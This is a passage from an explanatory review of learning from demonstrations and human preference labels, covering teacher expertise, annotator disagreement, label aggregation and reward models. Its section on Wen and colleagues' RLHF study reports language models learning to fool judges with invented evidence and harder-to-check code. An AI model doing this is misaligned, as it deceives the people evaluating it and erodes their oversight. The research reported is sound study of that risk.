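Each trainer then advised 100 new learners about a quarter of the time, telling them which action to take. Learners advised by the specialist did only slightly better than learners without a trainer, while those advised by the polymath improved faster and reached higher scores. The polymath's learners also behaved more alike, probably because the polymath could give sound advice in most of the situations they reached.

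When the researchers made 5% of the advice wrong, learners did nearly as well as with perfect advice, but at 20% they did only about as well as they would have alone. In this task, one wrong action could end the attempt and lose the learner a full point, so a trainer that was wrong in a few situations could cancel out much of the benefit of its good advice.

The experiment compared only one specialist with one polymath. Their scores also include early attempts, when they were still learning, so the polymath's lower average does not mean it ended up much worse at the task. The result supports choosing trainers who know more of the task, not weak performers. Another agent, which specialized in the longer path, scored −0.178 and also had large gaps in its knowledge.

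### Three teachers in simulated soccer

Human-Agent Transfer (HAT) trains an agent first from human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, tested it in Keepaway, a simulated soccer game in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. The reward is the time until the keepers lose the ball.

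A person first plays 20 short games with a keyboard. A program summarizes the person's choices as a few if-then rules based on distances and angles. For one teacher, it produced four rules, which predicted the teacher's choices with 87% accuracy. The agent mostly follows the rules at first. As training continues, it relies less on them and more on its own estimates of each action's value, while still trying some actions at random.

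Three people taught the agent. Teacher A had years of research experience with Keepaway. Teacher B was new to the game but practiced for about 100 games before recording. Teacher C was an expert in learning from demonstration but new to Keepaway, and practiced for only ten games. For each set of demonstrations, Taylor and colleagues averaged ten training runs of 30 simulated hours.

They also combined the longest ten games from A and C, and the shortest ten from each. They handicapped teacher B in two ways, by running the game about five times faster and by forbidding passes to the farther teammate. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are average game lengths in seconds, and the second gives the difference from an agent without a teacher before any practice. The last column adds up the hourly averages over the training run.

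| Demonstrations | Teacher's own games | Agent's head start | Agent's final score | Total over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.3 | 380 |
| Teacher A | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
| Teacher A, random half | 7.5 | −2.23 | 15.8 | 407 |
| Teacher B | 10.5 | 3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| Teacher C | 11.3 | 0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| Best of A and C | 17.2 and 18.0 | 2.15 | 15.7 | 431 |
| Worst of A and C | 4.6 | 0.37 | 16.1 | 419 |
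| Teacher B, faster game | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |
| Teacher B, one pass forbidden | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |

Teacher A had the most experience of Keepaway, but A's agent had the lowest final score of any taught agent. B's and C's agents finished with significantly higher scores than the agent without a teacher, while A's did not. However, C, not A, was the best player in the recorded games, by a small margin. The experiment therefore shows that years of research on a task did not guarantee better play or better teaching, but it does not show a better performer teaching worse.

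The quality of play affected how fast the agent learned more than how well it finally performed. The best games gave the agent a larger head start and a higher total than the worst games, but a slightly lower final score. Handicapping B removed the head start and lowered the total but did not significantly change the final score. In every case, the agent eventually outlasted its teacher's usual game by several seconds, though the hand-picked best games were longer than the agent's.

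Three people are too few to show what kind of expertise makes a good teacher. Only one person represents each background, so its effect can't be separated from that person's style, amount of practice and luck. Ten training runs per teacher reduce the noise in the agent's learning, but the sample is still three teachers. The recordings were also short. A random half of A's games averaged 7.5 seconds, so the other half must have averaged about 13.3, and that difference is far larger than any between the three teachers. Taylor and colleagues limit their claims of significance to these three people.

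*Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations* (Wang and Taylor, 2017) later compared two styles of Keepaway played by the same person. In the simple style, the player passed only when opponents came close. In the complex style, the player passed often and deliberately varied the choice between reasonable actions. The games lasted almost equally long, 10.5 and 10.1 seconds, but HAT's rules predicted the simple play more accurately (91%, compared with 84%). HAT also learned more from the simple play, with a total over the first five hours of 72.8, compared with 62.7 for the complex play and 47.2 without demonstrations.

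A learner that followed the demonstrations only when it was confident it could predict them reached 76.9 with the simple play and 75.1 with the complex play. The complex play therefore contained nearly as much useful information, but HAT's rules failed to capture it. An expert who adapts to circumstances can look inconsistent to a learner whose model is too simple. The player also imitated a novice, in games lasting 7.45 seconds. HAT got a smaller head start from these games than from the simple play (1.44 seconds, compared with 2.53), but the confidence-based learner got a similar one from both (3.49 and 3.42).

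### When skill still pays

A learner that only imitates usually cannot do much better than its demonstrations, so in most cases the demonstrator's skill still matters, as it did with the robomimic operators. A more skilled demonstrator should be the better choice if the learner can observe what the demonstrator relies on, its model can capture the demonstrator's choices, and the data include the situations the learner will get into. If one of these conditions fails, the learner can lose more performance through poor copying than it gains from the demonstrator's extra skill.

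An agent that continues with reinforcement learning after the demonstrations can discover better actions for itself, although very poor demonstrations may still slow it down. *Enhanced Learning from Multiple Demonstrations with a Two-level Structured Approach* (Zhang and Taylor, 2018) used HAT in a Mario game with good and bad artificial demonstrators. The good demonstrators averaged 3,408 points and gave the agent a head start of 565 points, while the bad ones averaged −268 and gave it a head start of 58. Over 50,000 games, the bad demonstrations still improved on learning alone by just over half as much as the good ones did.

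Practice corrects the flaws an agent learned from its teacher only if the agent comes across something better. In Keepaway, the agent receives a reward for every moment it keeps the ball, so it can soon tell whether a different pass helps. In the door puzzle, an agent that has learned to open unlocked doors receives nothing for trying the lock until it happens to enter the whole code. In Weihs and colleagues' experiments with this puzzle, the usual ways of combining imitation with reinforcement learning gave an average reward of −0.17, slightly worse than the 0 from reinforcement learning alone.

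Their own method trained an agent that earned the full 1 point available without knowing where the prize was. The method trains a second imitator alongside the agent to check how well the agent's information predicts the expert's action. The agent mainly imitates where the prediction is good and mainly learns from reward where it is poor. It can therefore copy how the expert handles the lock while ignoring which door the expert chooses.

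## Do expert judges prefer different answers, and what does a language model learn from them?

A person who labels preferences only has to recognize the better result, so unsteady hands and awkward controls matter much less than in a demonstration. But recognizing the better of two language model answers may take knowledge of chemistry or tax law, or an hour of checking. The reward model learns from the judge's choice, whatever the reason for it.

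### How often judges agree

In early work on training language models from preferences, the researchers served as the experts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that when an author and a hired labeler each picked the best of several summaries, they picked the same one only 38% of the time. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers choose between two summaries and managed them more closely. During paid training, labelers saw which summary the researchers preferred and why, and only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the training data, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

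These rates are compatible with fairly accurate judges. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and two judges each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 73% corresponds to a p of about 0.84, meaning each person errs on about one pair in six. This estimate assumes that each pair has a right answer. Without one, agreement doesn't measure accuracy. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have corrected oversights, but it may also have led some of them to defer to a colleague.

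Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers uses answer pairs from MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs, which came from six language models. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward models that uses the dataset, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

The two experts on a pair disagreed about half the time. This rate is not directly comparable with the 27% disagreement among the summary researchers, because MultiPref judges could also call a tie. About 26% of all labels are ties in the version of the data that *ResponseRank* used. Two people assigning labels at random in roughly those proportions would disagree about two-thirds of the time, so the experts agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

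Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than most, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a group.

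A second comparison in the same paper gives reason for caution in attributing the gap to expertise. For MT-Bench, an older benchmark, its creators and recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Two groups of qualified judges thus reversed each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did. The two datasets differ in their questions and models, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a reversal rate near 9% is not in itself evidence that crowdworkers lack knowledge.

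Experts and crowdworkers ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, because the cases where they preferred different answers went in both directions and mostly canceled out in the average. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching from one group to the other would have an 86% chance of changing the order.

Disagreement between judges can affect a reward model more than a ranking because the reward model learns from individual labels. Random reversals would mainly add noise to its training, but if one group of judges regularly favored longer answers, the reward model would learn to favor them too. Jha expects reward models to be sensitive to the choice of judges but did not train any to test this.

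### What they disagree about

Most disagreements involve matters of taste or unclear requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs where annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The researchers read samples from both and recorded the causes of each disagreement, often more than one. The table shows the main causes, excluding refusals to answer.

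| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

The samples were small. The researchers drew up the list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, then used another 50 from each to check whether they could apply it consistently. Their agreement with one another was moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

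Experts have the clearest advantage over crowdworkers when an answer contains errors, but errors contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would not obviously settle disagreements over format, such as whether a list is better than a paragraph. However, counting disagreements can badly understate how much errors matter, because an error that all four judges miss produces no disagreement.

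### What judges miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how many errors crowdworkers overlook. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound authoritative in some outputs and cautious and unsure in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked each output for several types of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

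| Style of the output | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Misrepresents the request, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the writing became more confident, the authors found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. In assertive text, the crowdworkers reported about one-eleventh as many as the authors did. The authors' sample works out at about 60 outputs per style, too few to be sure that assertive text contained more errors than cautious text. For assertive text and text with no instruction, the gap between the authors and the crowdworkers is too wide to be explained by sampling.

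The authors were not specialists in the subjects of these texts, so their advantage may have come from having more time and motivation. Crowdworkers were paid £0.60 to check a pair of outputs and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. With more time, they might have found many of the same errors. The authors also knew which effect they were looking for. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how haste affects judges than of how a lack of education does.

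Style also affected overall scores. Outputs that people rated as more assertive received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did outputs with more complex language (0.53). Some of this may be justified, since an assertive answer can also be a better one, and models given the cautious instruction refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without it. Longer outputs also scored higher, until they became repetitive. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

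People's general impression of an answer can also affect how they rate its accuracy, even when they are asked to rate accuracy separately. In some pairs, one of the outputs answered a different request from the one the crowdworkers saw. The crowdworkers marked these outputs as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

### How a preference for confidence reaches the model

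A reward model fitted to such judgments can learn to reward a confident tone. Suppose a judge's choice depends on the difference between two answers in correctness, Δc, and in confidence, Δs:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(aΔc + bΔs).

The weights a and b measure how much each difference matters to the judge. A careful expert might have a = 2 and b = 0.5, and a hurried layperson a = 0.3 and b = 1. Both compare a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one, where the answers differ by 1 on each measure. The expert picks the correct answer with probability σ(2 − 0.5), or 82%, and the layperson with probability σ(0.3 − 1), or 33%.

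More labels from the layperson would only make the estimate of the same weights more precise. A low rationality coefficient can't describe this judge either, because even with a β of 0 the correct answer would win half the time. If a learner treats the layperson as a noisy expert, additional labels will therefore confirm the errors instead of correcting them.

Training makes the language model more likely to produce whatever raises the score. If a confident tone is easier to produce than a correct answer, the model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

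### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the models against substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. They also used a task-specific reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A pilot study had shown that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so this reward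 approximated how people would evaluate the programs.

Human judges then evaluated the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. The 35 judges for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, were native English speakers with experience of similar work. They had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test cases they wrote. All judges earned more for correct verdicts.

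In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
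| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the reading task, the judges were only slightly better before training than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between the two answers, and they became worse with the task-specific reward model.

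After training, the model supported wrong answers about the stories with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. Judges therefore relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The judges of the programs spent slightly longer on each one after the model was trained (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

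These judges had relevant skills, but even a practiced reader cannot study a story of several thousand words in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' ability or time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a specialist would have resisted the misleading answers. They also trained models to maximize correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often. People without time limits had set the standard of correctness by agreeing on answers to the story questions and writing an average of 34 tests for each programming problem. This supports training on careful checks, but the gain could come from time as much as from expertise.

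### A flaw in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore judge whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the text. The language model itself received only the beginning of the story, which for about 86–88% of the questions was not enough to determine the answer. A model that usually cannot work out the right answer can do little to raise its score except argue more persuasively. The programming setup also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

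Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general type of reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but again left out the text missing from the original setup, accuracy hardly rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward increased.

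Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation by human judges or rerun the other two setups. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured are still valid for the models they trained, but those models are poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

The flaw makes the experiment more informative about uninformed judges, because a reward model that was not given the story is in the same position as a person judging an argument without access to its source. Training against this reward model made the arguments more persuasive without making the answers more accurate. In the corrected version, a reward model fitted to general human preferences was enough to guide the language model toward correct answers. Its labels did not have to come from experts on these stories,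 probably because a reward model built from a language model can use the text itself. Access to the relevant information can therefore matter as much as the expertise of the people who supplied the labels.

### Would expert labels train a better model?

Researchers could test this directly with MultiPref by training one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels for the same answers, then training a language model against each. Neither Jha nor Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison, so their results show how the labels differ but not how much better or worse the final models would be.

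Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labelers who disagreed with the researchers did not improve the reward model's accuracy. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but still better to include than to leave out. An imperfect label can add information as long as its errors are not too systematic. Similarly, some clumsy robot demonstrations improved an agent trained by imitation.

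That experiment dates from 2020, when reward models had more to learn from ordinary labelers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. In those cases, a hurried label from a non-expert may add almost nothing, while an expert can still help by finding errors the reward model misses. The argument applies only where experts can detect that one answer is better than another, and not where the goal is to match public taste, because the public's own preferences are the standard there.

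Reward models also tend to favor one answer clearly even when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict a score from 1 to 5, using combined scores from several annotators. When annotators agreed on a winner, the predicted scores of the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. The gap was still 1.22 points when annotators preferred different answers, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. A language model trained with these scores would be strongly rewarded for one style even where people were divided.

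This problem would remain with expert judges. If experts as a group prefer longer or more technical answers, the reward model could learn that preference along with their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. This made their reward models better at telling pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

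Some developers now use language models as judges, whose judgments can also match one group of people more closely than another. Jha tested three such models on MultiPref. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, it agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. This may be because the models learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha could not test this without access to the training data. The models' unreliability was a larger problem, because swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs.

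### When a layperson's view is the right standard

Calling crowdworkers wrong whenever they disagree with experts assumes that experts define the right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether they do depends on the annotators' role. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment by deciding cases as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, so that designers have a reason to follow even decisions they disagree with.

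The same person's label can therefore be an error in one role and correct in another. The table applies Coyne's distinctions to four questions.

| Question | Role of the annotators | Whose view sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | The designers |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The facts, which a qualified person is best placed to know |
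| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | The community, through a representative sample |
| Should the model take a side on a political controversy? | Authority | A representative group of the public |

A pharmacist's label should count for more than a layperson's on the medication question, because a thousand laypeople can all be wrong. On the question about the song, the label is meant to record the community's reaction. A linguist might predict that reaction well, but if the prediction differs from the community's actual reaction, the label should follow the community.

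The summary project fits the first role. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, so it was reasonable to check labelers against the researchers. But the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time before discussion, so on many pairs labelers had no single judgment to follow. Labelers would have a clearer standard if the researchers first discussed cases and wrote down their reasons.

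In Coyne's account, non-expert annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to give them this role. Crowdworkers are seldom such a sample. Among labelers on the summary project who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. Their preferences may be useful evidence, but they have no particular claim to speak for everyone who will use the model.

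Many annotation tasks combine several of these roles in one question. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person who has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" asks what it means. One answer mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other is simpler. A physicist can better judge whether each explanation is accurate, but someone who has never studied physics can better judge whether it is clear. When asked for a single overall preference, each judge has to assess both accuracy and clarity.

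MultiPref also recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Jha compared the overall choices of experts and crowdworkers, but comparing only their truthfulness preferences would test the value of subject knowledge more directly. That test would still be imperfect, because Hosking and colleagues showed that overall impressions can influence judgments of accuracy.

Coyne recommends collecting labels for each quality separately, with different annotators, instructions and ways of combining the results. For factual accuracy, a developer could recruit specialists and check whether they agree. For offensiveness, it could recruit a representative sample and record the share of people who object, since a majority vote would hide the objections of a large minority. Removing people because they disagree with the designers would make the sample less representative.

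Separate labels make annotation more expensive, and Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much accuracy should count against clarity or inoffensiveness. When annotators give only an overall preference, each of them makes that trade-off, and the label doesn't show how. Separate labels let a developer choose the weights openly, without asking a chemist to decide questions of taste.

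### Should developers discard inconsistent judges?

A judge's answer may also fail to reflect any stable opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing.

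When the same person rated two PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Disagreement between expert and lay values does not explain these differences, since they occur within one person.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined what happens after removing the less consistent annotators. They sorted the requests in PluriHarms into themes, such as types of harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

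inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings.

A value below 1 means that the annotator rated requests within a theme more alike than randomly selected requests. When the researchers split annotators at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half also removed many of the more lenient annotators.

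The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The simulation behind this figure repeatedly drew five annotators and counted each rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful." Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% refers to those 17 requests, the simulation covered only about 91. Verdicts also flip easily for requests with average ratings near 50, since a shift of a few points can move them across the threshold.

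The flipped verdicts show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Measuring consistency by the variance of a person's ratings within a theme can make careful raters look inconsistent. Suppose one theme contains a question about how museums store old gunpowder and a request for instructions to build a bomb. Someone who rates these 5 and 95 has high variance, while someone who rates both 90 has almost none. The second person looks more consistent but has missed an important difference. Asking people to rate the same request again would better test whether their opinions are stable.

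Screening annotators by background would probably not solve the problem either. Education, age, income, politics and several psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators. The study did not measure expertise in assessing harm, so specialists might still be more consistent.

Whether filtering is justified also depends on the annotators' role. If they provide evidence about a fact, it makes sense to give less weight to someone whose answers change at random. If they represent the public, a filter that mostly removes lenient people changes whose values count, even if it was only meant to remove noise. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, so they leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve one.

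## Can many novices replace one expert?

When expert labels are scarce, a developer can collect several novice labels for each item and combine them. This works well if the novices get different items wrong, but badly if they get the same ones wrong.

### Voting

Suppose each novice picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one novice's error on a pair doesn't change the chance of another's. A majority of three is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. A majority vote of nine such novices matches one expert who is right 90% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, as long as each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

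Now suppose every novice misjudges the same fifth of the pairs, perhaps because the worse answer contains an error only a specialist would notice. If novices are right 87.5% of the time on the other pairs, each is still right 70% of the time overall. The table compares these two cases with a set of pairs on which a novice has only a 40% chance of being right.

| Votes per pair | Independent errors | A fifth of pairs fool everyone | Most novices are wrong |
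|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% | 26.7% |

In the second case, accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many novices vote. In the third, voting produces a less accurate label than a single novice would. The first two cases start from the same individual accuracy, so a developer cannot tell from novices' average accuracy whether more votes will help. Real crowds probably share some errors or tastes, since unanimous crowdworkers and unanimous experts sometimes picked opposite winners in Jha's comparison.

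### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A simple majority vote counts every labeler equally. A developer who knew each labeler's probability p of being right could do better by weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 2.20 and a novice who is right 60% of the time a weight of 0.41, so the expert would outvote five such novices but not six.

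Developers seldom know these probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate them from the labels alone. It applies the method to medical records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable.

The method works because accurate labelers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If two labelers err independently and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ whichever answer is correct, they agree with probability

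P(agreement) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which rearranges to

2P(agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 66% of items, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 54%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. If p is the probability that Ann is right, multiplying her two values and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and 60% for Cal.

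However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. The three labelers would agree exactly as often if they were right only 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule out this possibility, so the developer has to assume that labelers are mostly right.

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of labelers and possible answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method gives each labeler a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler gives each answer for each true answer. The method can start by treating the majority vote as the truth and using it to estimate each labeler's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

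Estimating separate error rates for each true answer can make a large difference. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. In another version, two of the twelve annotators were adversarial, meaning they were wrong more often than chance, and errors depended on the true category. Majority voting then recovered 79.4%, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. The study attributes this wider gap to the method's separate error rates for each category.

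The method can fail badly when novices make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time joins a large group of novices who all tend to mislabel the same fifth of the pairs. The group's consensus is wrong on that fifth, so the expert agrees with it on only 77% of all pairs, while each novice agrees with it on 90%. The method would rate the novices as more accurate than the expert and give their votes more weight.

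*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example of a similar failure with three language models as annotators. Two of them share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Dawid and Skene's method counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and picks the wrong label, even when given each model's correct error rates.

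*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in two cases. When most workers answer at random, they drown out the experts in a majority vote, but Dawid and Skene's method can find the experts and follow them. Majority voting does better when there are two types of item and some workers are experts on only one of them, because Dawid and Skene's method gives these workers most of the weight and mislabels the other type.

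### Estimating reliability from preferences

For preference labels, a learner can estimate a separate rationality coefficient β for each trainer, together with the quality of the items. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from −1 to 1, with a negative value for a trainer who tends to pick the worse option. Choices alone do not determine the scale of β, so the estimates show only how reliable trainers are relative to one another.

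The gain was small on real crowds. With about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that treats all workers alike. For the reading difficulty of short passages, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%. The faces data had already been screened with easy test questions, which left fewer bad workers to find. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers, the model that treats all workers alike got much worse, while their method declined much less.

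Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested what happens when most trainers are unreliable. Their method learns a reward model along with a positive or negative trust value for each trainer. The trust values start equal and the reward model starts by scoring everything the same, so the first step follows the majority. When three simulated trainers were reliable and one favored the worse option, the method learned the right ranking in all 200 runs. When those numbers were swapped, it learned the reverse ranking every time.

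The trainers in these tests each labeled different pairs, and the shared reward model connected their judgments. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability without paying several people to label each pair. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), by contrast, asks every member of the crowd about every pair.

Estimates of annotators' reliability can be inaccurate even when they rank the annotators correctly. *REALM* (2026), a method that learns annotators' reliability while fine-tuning a language model, ranked simulated annotators correctly on every dataset. On four tasks with several possible answers, it estimated the reliable annotator's reliability at between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true value of 0.9. On a task with two possible answers, its estimate was just 0.28.

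### How much one choice reveals

Errors have made trainers less useful in every case so far, but occasional errors also show how close two options are. A formula gives the size of this benefit.

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. After n independent choices, the standard error of a good estimate is roughly 1/√(nI), where I is the information in one choice. Let d be the true difference in quality and p = σ(βd) the chance that the trainer picks the better option. To find I, take the slope, with respect to d, of the logarithm of the probability of each choice. The slope is β(1 − p) if the trainer picks the better option and −βp if the trainer picks the worse one. The information is the average of the squared slopes:

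I = p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

The factor β² grows as the trainer becomes more reliable, but p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as errors disappear. For a fixed d, the product peaks when βd is about 2.4, where the trainer is right about 92% of the time. The table gives results for a clear difference and a slight one.

| β | Chance of being right, d = 1 | Information, d = 1 | Chance of being right, d = 0.2 | Information, d = 0.2 |
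|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 52% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 55% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 65% | 2.1 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.005 | 88% | 10.5 |

On the close pair, one answer from the trainer with β of 10 is worth about 42 answers from the trainer with β of 1. On the clear pair, the trainer with β of 1 has the advantage, by about the same factor. A trainer who always chooses the better option shows which option is better but not by how much.

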